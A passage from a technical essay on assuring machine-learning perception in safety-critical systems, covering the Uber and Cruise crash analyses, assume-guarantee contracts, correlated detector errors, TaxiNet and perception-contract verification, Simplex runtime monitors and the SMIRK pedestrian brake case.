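| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
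| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked the woman as she walked steadily across the road, but the software never predicted that she would cross. After most changes of class, it had only one position for her and could not calculate a speed, so it treated her as stationary. When a class lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would move along the lane instead of across it, because of the goal it assumed for her. Misclassifying her as a "vehicle" therefore also introduced an assumption about how she would move.

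The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Its engineers worried about false alarms, so they had also programmed a one-second delay for the software to check the hazard or the operator to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow gradually. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

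An earlier prediction would have helped. At Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from its approach speed of 72 km/h, if we ignore processing delays. It was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact.

Testing the classifier alone with people pushing bicycles could have revealed part of the problem, because the labels would have switched between vehicle, bicycle and other. But a team might have recorded these as tolerable errors, since the sensors had detected an obstacle each time. Testing the prediction program alone, with steady labels, would have shown it working as designed. To find the fault, the team had to test the prediction program with an object that moved smoothly while its label changed. They could have done this using a recorded track with altered labels, without a car or pedestrian.

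Part of the failure lay outside this interface. The designers had not allowed for jaywalking, and the software did not assign an explicit goal to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. Because this requirement was missing, the software could have passed a test against the existing ones. Uber could also have noticed the problem during road testing, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators told NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers.

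The brake interface also played a part. Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between competing commands. Switching off Volvo's system avoided the conflict but also removed a backup. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. Its braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

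After the crash, Uber changed the radar frequency and set priorities for braking commands so that Volvo's system could stay on. It also removed the one-second delay, kept an object's past positions when its class changed, and added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and weak oversight of operators. The software failed to brake because of the labels, but Uber had expected a developmental system to fail and relied on a person to catch the failures.

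### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. Cruise commissioned a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with regulators and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Cruise published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, combined the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

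The taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against her signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h. Until then, the taxi's software had correctly classified and tracked her. Almost two seconds before the impact, a trained model in that software had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But the planning software only considered whether either of them would cross the taxi's own path, so it didn't take the possible collision between them into account.

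The Nissan threw her into the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of the taxi and 0.78 seconds before it hit her. By then, the taxi was classifying her only intermittently. It sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before hitting her at about 30 km/h, and its left front wheel ran over her. The taxi stopped after 1.78 seconds.

The collision detection software then selected its response according to which side of the taxi the impact was on, which it worked out from the most recent tracking data. The woman lay so low and close that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore put her beside the taxi, and the software recorded a side impact. It would have kept the taxi still for a frontal impact of this kind, but for a side impact it ordered the taxi to pull over into the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane,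 but its map mislabelled the edge, so the software rejected the position and looked for another one further on.

The taxi set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged the woman for about six metres at up to 12 km/h, until her resistance made the wheels turn unevenly and the software stopped the car because of the apparent fault. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

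Exponent found that the error in classifying the woman did not contribute to the pull-over. After a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so an unknown object would have led to the same response. An error of perhaps a metre in a track's position caused the software to misclassify the impact and pull over. Element tests can therefore mislead about which errors matter, since the error in classifying the woman would have looked serious in a test of the classifier but had no effect on this decision.

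Tests of the detector alone would probably not have found the fault. They might have included very few people lying against a bumper, and would have counted each failure to detect one as a single miss. The collision software would have passed tests that used accurate tracks. An integration test could have combined a frontal impact with a missing or outdated track and checked that the taxi stayed still. The interface also lacked a safe value for uncertainty. With one, the tracking software could have reported "position unknown" and the collision software could have responded by stopping the taxi, even without the woman's location.

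Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided the earlier impact. Exponent concludes that it may not have been able to, even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a braking request 0.78 seconds before the impact would have been early enough, since the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before it. Koopman emphasizes that the taxi had time to stop and that its software effectively lost track of a person it had just tracked into a collision. Both agree that an attentive human driver would not have moved off again without investigating. Koopman adds that the taxi should at least have needed approval from remote staff to do so. Staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds, but it was already pulling over, so the operator interface had given them information too late to use.

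### Choosing integration tests

Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles before the crash, so they had a 5% to 39% chance of encountering at least one such event. For a 95% chance, they would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles. Once Cruise's engineers knew what to look for, they identified comparable circumstances in about three weeks by searching driving records and running simulations.

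The US Defense Department's 2025 guidebook warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. In a conventional project, engineers can hope that component tests have removed most faults before they connect the parts. When they integrate a trained model, they know that some errors will remain, so they need to find out what the receiving program does with them.

Engineers can systematically test how the tracker and planner handle detector errors by recording the detector's output during ordinary drives and then corrupting it. They might change a label, delete five rectangles in a row, shift a position by a metre or delay a result. Suppose they choose 20 such errors and insert each at 50 points in each of 100 recorded encounters, for a total of 100,000 tests. If each test takes ten seconds, one computer would need less than 12 days to run them all, and 100 computers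 would need about three hours. The tests show which errors the tracker and planner can tolerate, but not how often the detector will make them, and they cover only the errors the engineers thought to include.

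## From a verified element to claims about the system

To claim that the car will stop for a pedestrian, engineers need one argument that combines their evidence about the detector with their evidence about the programs that use its output. The third premise of the subsystem approach is that a verified element and verified interfaces together support claims about the system.

### Chaining contracts

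Such arguments usually rely on assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers give each part a contract, which pairs an assumption about the part's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. The part satisfies its contract if the guarantee is true whenever the assumption is. For the emergency brake at 50 km/h, with a pedestrian in the car's path, the contracts might be:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
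| Detector | Images come from the operational design domain | Never misses the same person in ten images in a row |
| Tracker | The detector never misses ten in a row | Reports the person's distance to within one metre |
| Planner | The reported distance is within one metre | Requests full braking while the person is at least 16.5 metres away |
| Brakes | The request comes at 16.5 metres or more | Stop the car within 16.3 metres |

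The engineers first check each part against its own contract. The car travels 4.2 metres while brake pressure builds up and another 12.1 before it stops, or 16.3 in total. The planner requests full braking the first time the tracker reports a person 19 metres away or less. The tracker may be off by one metre, and the car covers half a metre between reports and 0.7 metres while the planner responds. At worst, the person is 16.8 metres away when the brakes receive the request, which is more than the 16.3 metres the car needs to stop.

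Next, the engineers check that each guarantee implies the next part's assumption and that the last guarantee implies the requirement on the whole car:

A₁ ⇒ G₁ ⇒ A₂ ⇒ G₂ ⇒ … ⇒ the car stops in time

This second check can fail even if every part passes the first. If the tracker team could guarantee distances only to within three metres, the planner might not request braking until the person was 14.8 metres away. The car would then stop 1.5 metres too late, even though each team would pass its own tests.

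Contracts also let engineers re-test only the parts of a system that changed, whereas any change invalidates earlier tests of the whole system (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, *ScenicProver*, 2025). A new detector can replace the old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less.

The chain is a loop because braking affects the images. Hard braking might tip the car's nose down by one degree. The tracker would then place someone 17 metres from the camera at about 22 metres, and the planner might release the brakes. This could happen even if each part met its contract while the car was level. To rule it out, the engineers need another contract, for example that the tracker corrects for the car's tilt.

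### Why the detector is the weak link

No team can guarantee that a trained detector will never miss ten images in a row, but a team can offer a statistical guarantee, such as the earlier limit of 9 failed encounters in 100,000, with 95% confidence. The engineers then have to add up failure probabilities as well as check implications. Adding the 1 failure in 100,000 expected of the brakes gives the limit of 10 in 100,000 for the whole car. The sum is a safe upper limit even if the failures are correlated, because overlapping failures can only make the total smaller.

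Vin and colleagues turn this into a rule for two parts. If tests show with confidence c₁ that the first contract holds with probability at least p₁, and with confidence c₂ that the second holds with probability at least p₂, then both hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1, with confidence c₁ · c₂

The confidences multiply only if the engineers gathered the two pieces of evidence independently. Even then, ten parts with 95% confidence each give only 60% confidence in the whole, so the evidence for each part must support a higher confidence than the system requires.

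The detector's assumption is harder to check than a brake controller's supply voltage, which a voltmeter can confirm is between 9 and 16 volts. No instrument can confirm that an image belongs to the operational design domain, because nobody can list everything that might appear on a road. A contract is also satisfied whenever its assumption is false, so if the domain excludes snow, a detector that fails in every snowstorm can still satisfy its contract. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), a research agenda for robots and similar systems, warns that changes in the environment may invalidate assumptions built into later modules, and that existing verification techniques struggle to connect neural perception to guarantees about the whole system.

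### Ten misses in a row

The detector's guarantee must also cover the kind of error that makes the system fail. Suppose the detector misses 5% of images of pedestrians, and the car fails to brake if the detector misses the same person in ten images in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the person in ten given images is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector misses one pedestrian in 20 in every image and never misses the others, the chance is 5%, even though the miss rate per image is the same.

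Real detectors are somewhere in between. Let r be the chance that the detector misses a person in an image, given that it missed them in the previous one. If only the previous image matters, the chance of missing ten given images is 0.05 · r⁹:

| Chance of a miss after a miss (r) | Chance of missing ten given images |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 150 |
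| 90% | 1 in 50 |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1 in 20 |

Independence is the least plausible of these, since a person's coat, the light and the background hardly change in a thirtieth of a second. A two-second encounter also has 60 images, so a run of ten misses could start at any of the first 51. About 1 encounter in 400 would contain such a run with r at 50%, and about 11% would with r at 90%. The 11% is worse than the result under full correlation because the misses are spread over more people.

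The requirement therefore has to limit runs of misses by allowing the detector to miss the same person ten times in a row in at most 9 of 100,000 encounters. Engineers can verify this with the failure-free test on recorded encounters described earlier, but not with any number of unrelated photographs, because these contain no consecutive images of the same person.

The number ten comes from the tracker. If a new version of the tracker lost people after five misses, a detector with r at 50% would miss five given images about once in 320 times, instead of ten given images once in 10,000. The old evidence about the unchanged detector would still be correct, but the evidence would no longer support the claim about the car. So premise 3 needs the condition that engineers have to derive the element's requirement from what the rest of the system can tolerate, and derive it again when the rest changes.

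### Starting from the system's specification

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, examined what it would take to prove AI-based systems correct against mathematical requirements. Nobody can write such a requirement for recognising a car in an image, but the requirement for the whole system can be very short, for example that the distance to the vehicle ahead never reaches zero. They proposed that engineers specify only the whole system and split the analysis between the learned part and everything else. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit from Seshia's group, follows the same principle.

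In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) tried this on a simulated emergency brake. Falsification means searching for an input that makes the system violate its requirement. The car approached a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph (64 km/h) from up to 60 metres away. Radar measured distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that the car relied on a camera and an image classifier to detect obstacles.

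The search had four steps:

1. They treated the classifier as always right and found the combinations of speed and distance from which the car avoided a crash.
2. They repeated this with a classifier that was always wrong.
3. They kept the combinations that were safe in the first case but not in the second. Only in this "region of uncertainty" can the classifier's errors decide whether the car crashes.
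4. They looked for pictures from this region that the real classifier got wrong, and ran the whole simulation with them.

For the last step, Dreossi and colleagues generated pictures of a car on a desert road and varied its sideways position, distance and brightness. The image classifier AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. With one such picture, the simulated car crashed when it started at 40 km/h from 40 metres away. Other errors were harmless, such as one where the simulated car started at 45 km/h from 50 metres away. When they moved the stationary vehicle to the side in one of the crash cases, AlexNet recognised it and the simulated car avoided it.

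A second classifier, Inception-v3, made an isolated error on a picture of a car less than five metres away. At that distance the system used only radar, so the error made no difference. A test of the classifier alone would have counted it like any other error.

In a second experiment, a small network had to recognise cows on the road in a driving simulator. It reached 95% accuracy on its validation images, but most of the misclassified images the search found led to collisions.

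The method works with a network of any size because it only needs the network's outputs. The environment was far simpler than a road, with one stationary vehicle, perfect radar and three kinds of variation. The researchers also specified by hand how the pictures corresponded to distances. The search can find failures but cannot prove that none remain. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same split could support a proof if engineers could cover the whole region of uncertainty.

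How much the split helps depends on the rest of the system. Radar made the classifier irrelevant in many situations, but with the camera-only brake, an always-wrong detector would never trigger braking for anyone. The region of uncertainty would therefore contain every encounter the brake is supposed to handle.

### TaxiNet in closed loop

Always-right and always-wrong classifiers are extreme stand-ins for the real one. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath also use probabilistic stand-ins, which make errors as often as the real network did on test data. Engineers can use these to estimate how likely the system is to fail.

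*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight on. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than eight metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

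They reduced the position to five classes and the heading to three, and ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images. For the heading, it gave these answers:

| True heading | "Straight" | "Left" | "Right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages and a similar table for position replace the camera and the network. Together with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft, they form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

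Readers can work out the first two steps by hand from the published tables. Suppose the aircraft starts on the line and heading straight. Given TaxiNet's error rates, the controller has a 61% chance of steering straight on, a 27% chance of steering right and a 12% chance of steering left. If it steers right, the aircraft is then to the right of the line and heading right. From there, TaxiNet's errors give the controller a 3.7% chance of steering right again, which takes the heading past 35 degrees. The chance of failing this way within two steps is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. Steering left first adds almost nothing to the chance of failure, because TaxiNet rarely misjudges an aircraft that is heading left.

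This could not have been inferred from the overall heading accuracy of 70%, because it depends on which error occurs in which position and what the controller does next. The program PRISM does the same calculations for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, regardless of the network's size.

The 1% is not a failure rate for a real aircraft. With only three headings, two wrong turns are enough to fail. The tables are also estimates from a finite number of images. When Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for this, their software could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

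They also assume that the images are representative and that their distribution does not change. In the Markov chain, TaxiNet's error is drawn independently at each step, given the aircraft's current position and heading, so an error caused by glare in one image does not raise the modeled probability of the same error in the next. This is close to the independence assumption that gave 1 in 10 trillion for the pedestrian detector.

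### Bright and dark taxiways

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, partly removed this assumption. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and built a separate table of errors for each. The network's accuracy for heading was 91% in bright light and 54% in the dark. They then calculated the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centre line in two stretches of 20 steps, for an aircraft that starts on the line and heading straight with a probability of at least 90%:

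| First stretch | Second stretch | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed at every step | Mixed at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the result from a single pooled table. That table treats the light on the taxiway as changing at random from one image to the next, which no aircraft encounters. A developer who relied on this result would greatly underestimate the danger at night and would not know that the worst-case probability of failure is about 18 times higher in the dark than in bright light.

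Because nobody knows in advance how the light will change, Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for stretches in any order. Suppose that, from an acceptable range of starting conditions, every kind of stretch fails with a probability of at most ε and otherwise leaves the aircraft within that range. Then k stretches fail with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε at 1%, the bound for 50 stretches is 39%. This bound is valid but loose, so it is most useful for short journeys or very reliable systems.

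The method also worked for a simulated model race car that uses laser measurements. When the car started from good initial positions, its worst-case probability of failure was 7% on a circuit of four right turns and 34% on one of four left turns. The analysis needs an expert to list the conditions and supply representative data for each. Within each condition, it still treats errors as independent, so it would not model a dirty lens that causes the same mistake for a minute.

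### Perception contracts

Other researchers seek a guarantee instead of a probability. A perception contract specifies which perception outputs are acceptable in each state of the system. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) presents algorithms that construct such contracts. It builds on *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues), which approximates perception using system-level safety requirements, data and an analysis of the programs that receive the perception output.

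Let h(x, e) be what perception reports when the system is in state x and the environment is e. Let R be a set of safe states, E′ a set of environments and M(x) the set of acceptable reports. As *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains, a perception contract combines two ideas. In symbols, they are roughly:

1. Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x) for every x in R and every e in E′.
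2. Safety: if the system starts in R and every report is in M(x), it stays in R.

The first condition is the requirement the network must meet. The second involves only the controller and the physics, so engineers can often prove it without analysing the network.

In the emergency brake example, the planner brakes at any report of 19 metres or less. By the time the person is 17.5 metres away, the report must therefore be in that range. With the person 40 metres away, any report is acceptable as far as stopping in time is concerned. An overestimate of five metres thus satisfies the contract at 40 metres and violates it at 17.5. A limit on the average error would treat the two alike. (The contract also allows the car to brake for someone 40 metres away, so a separate requirement has to limit false alarms.)

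*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* evaluated its contracts on an electric vehicle that tracks lanes and a farm robot that follows rows of crops. The contracts also performed well on images recorded while the systems were running. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied an aircraft that lands on a runway and a drone that flies through a series of gates. These systems have 6 and 12 state variables, such as positions and speeds. The method identified conditions in which the aircraft and the drone were safe, and others, such as a low sun, that could make vision-based control unsafe.

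In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) generalise the method from staying within safe limits to reaching a target. They use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the system approaches its target. If it falls for every report that the contract allows, an aircraft on approach will converge on the right path. They then work backwards to find the range of light and weather in which the network meets the contract. The analysis thus produces the operational design domain, which engineers would otherwise have to specify first.

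*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) presents another variant, which starts from the reported value and bounds how wrong it might be, so that the controller can leave a margin. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses contracts while the system is running to correct the reported values.

All of these contracts specify what the detector must do without defining a pedestrian, which partly answers the objection that nobody can specify a learned element. But engineers still judge conformance from data. A detector that meets its contract on a million images from E′ may still violate it on the next one, and E′ includes only the variations that somebody thought of. Watson and colleagues also point out that if the network occasionally violates the contract, the contract alone gives no estimate of how safe the system is. For a detector that sometimes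 misses people, engineers would need both a contract and a failure rate.

### Combining proofs with tests

ScenicProver, a tool by Vin and colleagues, lets engineers divide a system into parts with contracts and support each contract with a proof, a simulation test or an explicit assumption. The tool then calculates a bound for the whole system and produces an assurance case, a structured argument that shows which evidence supports which claim.

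One of their two examples is an emergency brake that must keep a car from getting too close to the car ahead. It uses the median of three distance measurements, from a radar, a laser and a learned camera system. They assume the radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera system has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three measurements are close to the true distance, so the median must be close too, whatever the camera system measures.

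This proof covered 35% of the simulated situations, so Vin and colleagues could use all their testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could claim that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, with 99.8% confidence. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%. In the second example, where a drone flies along a wall in wind, proof covered 53% of the situations and the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%.

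Writing the proofs for the brake by hand took significant time. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. A separate program, Lean, checks every proof, so engineers don't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote it.

These results are decent evidence that engineers can soundly combine different kinds of evidence, but weaker evidence about trained models. The "camera" in the brake example was the true distance plus a small random error, with no network or images. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The bounds are also far below what a car maker would want. A bound of 94.59% still allows about 5,400 failures in 100,000 cases, compared with the 10 allowed for the pedestrian brake.

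Proof mainly reduces the amount of testing. Suppose the car maker added a radar to the pedestrian brake and could prove that, in half of all encounters, detection never fails. The overall limit of 9 failures in 100,000 would then allow 18 in 100,000 in the other half. The engineers would need about 16,700 failure-free encounters instead of 33,300, all from the half that the proof does not cover. That half would probably include the small children and the heavy rain, so these recordings would also be the hardest to collect.

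## Checking the AI element while it runs

Collecting enough recordings of small children in heavy rain to show that the detector is right may be impractical before the car goes on sale. Engineers can instead treat the detector as untrusted and surround it with parts simple enough to verify, so that its errors rarely lead to accidents. This is probably the best defence of the subsystem approach, because the argument for the whole system then depends mostly on conventional parts.

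### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. It has a complex, unverified controller that performs well, a simple safety controller that has been verified, and a monitor that switches control between them. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and credit Sha (2001) with the idea of using "simplicity to control complexity". The complex controller can be a neural network or even a human pilot, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

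Suppose the car maker adds a learned speed controller and keeps a conventional program that can only brake. The monitor only has to calculate whether the braking program could still stop the car, not assess how well the learned controller drives. Volvo's built-in emergency braking could have played a similar role in Uber's test car if Uber had left it on.

The monitor has to switch to the safety controller early enough for that controller to keep the system safe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test for this. At each step, the monitor calculates what would happen if the complex controller stayed in control for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. If the result is safe, the complex controller keeps control; otherwise, the monitor switches immediately.

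Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary lorry, the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, and the learned controller can accelerate by up to 3 metres per second squared. Before the next check, the car could cover 1.4 metres and reach 14.2 metres per second. It would then travel 4.3 metres while brake pressure builds up and 12.6 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore switch when the lorry is 18.3 metres away, or 19.3 metres if the measured distance may be off by a metre.

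A monitor set to switch at 16.3 metres, the distance the car needs to stop if braking starts immediately, could switch too late. If the lorry is 16.4 metres away at one check, the monitor does nothing for another 0.1 seconds, and the car could hit the lorry at about 20 km/h.

Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out, the guarantee fails if the monitor or the safety controller does not run correctly in every cycle. If the monitor and both controllers share a processor, a processor crash stops the safety controller too.

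Later designs relax some of the original conditions. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace proving the safety controller correct in advance. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adds assume-guarantee contracts, so a system with several controllers can run uncertified ones and still satisfy its contracts.

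### The aviation standard

The standards body ASTM published its version of this idea, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers run-time assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance" for functions that developers cannot certify by the usual methods. ASTM wrote the standard mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The appendices describe a machine learning autopilot and a system that prevents an aircraft from flying into the ground.

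F3269 calls the safety controller a recovery function and allows a person to fill that role. It also adds an input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor and the other verified parts use it. Nagarajan and colleagues, describing a draft of the revision, explain that these parts need the same assurance level as the function they protect. If that function is at level A, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must also be at level A.

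Developers also have to check that, in every condition where the complex function will operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must add it or disallow operation in that condition. For example, an uncrewed aircraft that relies on a parachute for recovery may be unprotected close to the ground, where the parachute has no time to open.

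### "Safe use of AI"

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, make the general case for such designs. They contrast "safe AI", where developers try to make the AI itself trustworthy, with "safe use of AI", where the system stays safe when the AI is wrong. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Testing is not enough to justify confidence in a critical system. Engineers also need to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties it needs.
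2. They can know this about conventional software, but they do not know exactly how trained models work.
3. They should therefore treat trained models as untrusted black boxes.
4. External checks during operation can catch the models' errors, and several layers of defence can prevent any single failure from causing an accident.
5. A system with a specific purpose has hazards that engineers can identify and quantify, so they can work out how dependable the system must be.

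Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should stop pursuing "safe AI" and instead build systems that use AI safely. The argument fits self-driving cars best because they have much conventional engineering around the AI.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also opens with the claim about testing. The claim is convincing for failure rates too low to measure before launch. It matters less for a limit of 9 failures in 100,000 encounters, which engineers can test with enough resources, although a test result still doesn't show why the detector works.

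Developers need not treat every trained model as a black box, because solvers have proved properties of small networks, such as those in ACAS Xu, for whole regions of inputs. Nagarajan and colleagues also draw a more moderate lesson from 2016 work on autopilots by Hook and colleagues, which is that developers can take partial credit for assurance work already done on the complex function.

The argument depends mostly on the external checks. These checks are easiest when the AI element outputs a command, as in the lorry example. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard for perception may need AI, because perception is difficult without it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also recommends Simplex where complete verification is infeasible, but as a complement to evidence from design and testing.

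### When the monitor is also a trained model

A monitor can flag a pedestrian that the detector missed only if it has its own way of finding pedestrians. This is the oracle problem again, but here it must be solved 30 times a second. The monitor will therefore often be a second trained model.

Suppose the detector errs in 1% of cases and the monitor misses 1% of those errors. If the two fail independently, 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 case in 10,000, gets through. But both models may have learned from similar images and may use the same camera, so a dark coat that hides a person from one may hide her from the other. Let s be the share of the detector's errors that always defeat the monitor, and suppose that the monitor misses 1% of the rest. The share of all cases that get through is

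0.01 · (s + (1 − s) · 0.01)

| Errors that always defeat the monitor (s) | Cases that get through, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 30% | 31 |

At 30%, about 3 cases in 1,000 get through. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other errors would only lower the figure from 30.7 to 30.1 in 10,000. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, who chaired the committee behind the 2025 report, wants safety-critical systems to reach one error in a billion, and even 1 in 10,000 is far above that.

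Bloomfield and Rushby ask for checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of the detector's errors, engineers need about 300 errors, and the monitor must catch them all. If the detector errs in 1% of cases, that takes 30,000 cases. Testing the detector and monitor together on the same 30,000 cases, with no missed errors, would show directly that the combined failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The monitor makes the system safer, but it does not reduce the testing needed to demonstrate a low failure rate unless engineers can justify in some other way that the monitor fails independently of the detector.

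A different kind of sensor would help. A radar can detect something solid ahead without recognising it as a person, and engineers can check the radar by conventional methods. However, the car may also brake for a rubbish bin. Researchers have designed versions of Simplex to handle faults in obstacle detection, including Perception Simplex, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites.

In aviation, F3269 requires a monitor to have the same assurance level as the function it protects, and EASA does not yet accept supervised learning in constituents with level A or B items. Where both rules apply, developers cannot use a learned monitor for the functions whose failure would do the most harm.

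### Unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also detect conditions in which errors are likely. A novelty detector raises an alarm when an input does not resemble the training data, and a domain detector raises one when the system leaves its operational design domain. The National Academies want systems to have both. Their warning about assumptions that nobody can check before deployment applies particularly to these detectors.

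A novelty detector can miss an unfamiliar object because of how the network represents images. The detector compares the network's internal representation of a new object with those of familiar objects, but a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. If everyone in the training images stood upright, the network may never have learned to represent posture. It might then give a person lying in the road a representation similar to that of a patch of tarmac, and the detector would not flag the person as novel.

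A novelty detector's error rate is also hard to measure, because engineers usually want to train on any images they have of an unfamiliar object, and the object is then no longer unfamiliar. Suppose they instead hold back images of 20 kinds of object for testing, from deer to shopping trolleys, and the detector flags 95% of them. The same rate will apply on the road only if those 20 kinds represent the things that nobody thought of. Collecting more images of the same 20 kinds does not make this more certain.

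Domain detectors are easier to evaluate, because engineers can list many ways of leaving the domain and collect examples of dusk, fog and snow. The engineers still have to assume that the examples represent every way of leaving it. A detector that uses a camera to recognise fog will also make errors. The National Academies add that researchers still need benchmark data sets for both kinds of detector.

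### SMIRK

*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of validation methods for AI agents, finds that most papers on monitoring describe local safeguards without connecting them to requirements, simulation and assurance evidence. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) made that connection in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They built a pedestrian emergency brake called SMIRK and published a complete assurance case for its learned component.

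SMIRK exists only in a simulator, with clear daylight, a rural road, at most one pedestrian and speeds up to 70 km/h. It works in this order:

1. A radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds.
2. A trained detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. A second trained model, called an autoencoder, compresses the part of the image around the detection into 1,024 numbers and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object does not resemble the training data.
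4. A conventional program rejects implausible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. The car brakes if the detection passes these checks.

The autoencoder can therefore prevent braking but cannot cause it. Borg and colleagues wanted to avoid "ghost braking", where the car brakes for something that is not a person. They reasoned that a driver can brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses but can do nothing about a sudden, unnecessary stop.

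An independent team tested the component on images that the developers had not used:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

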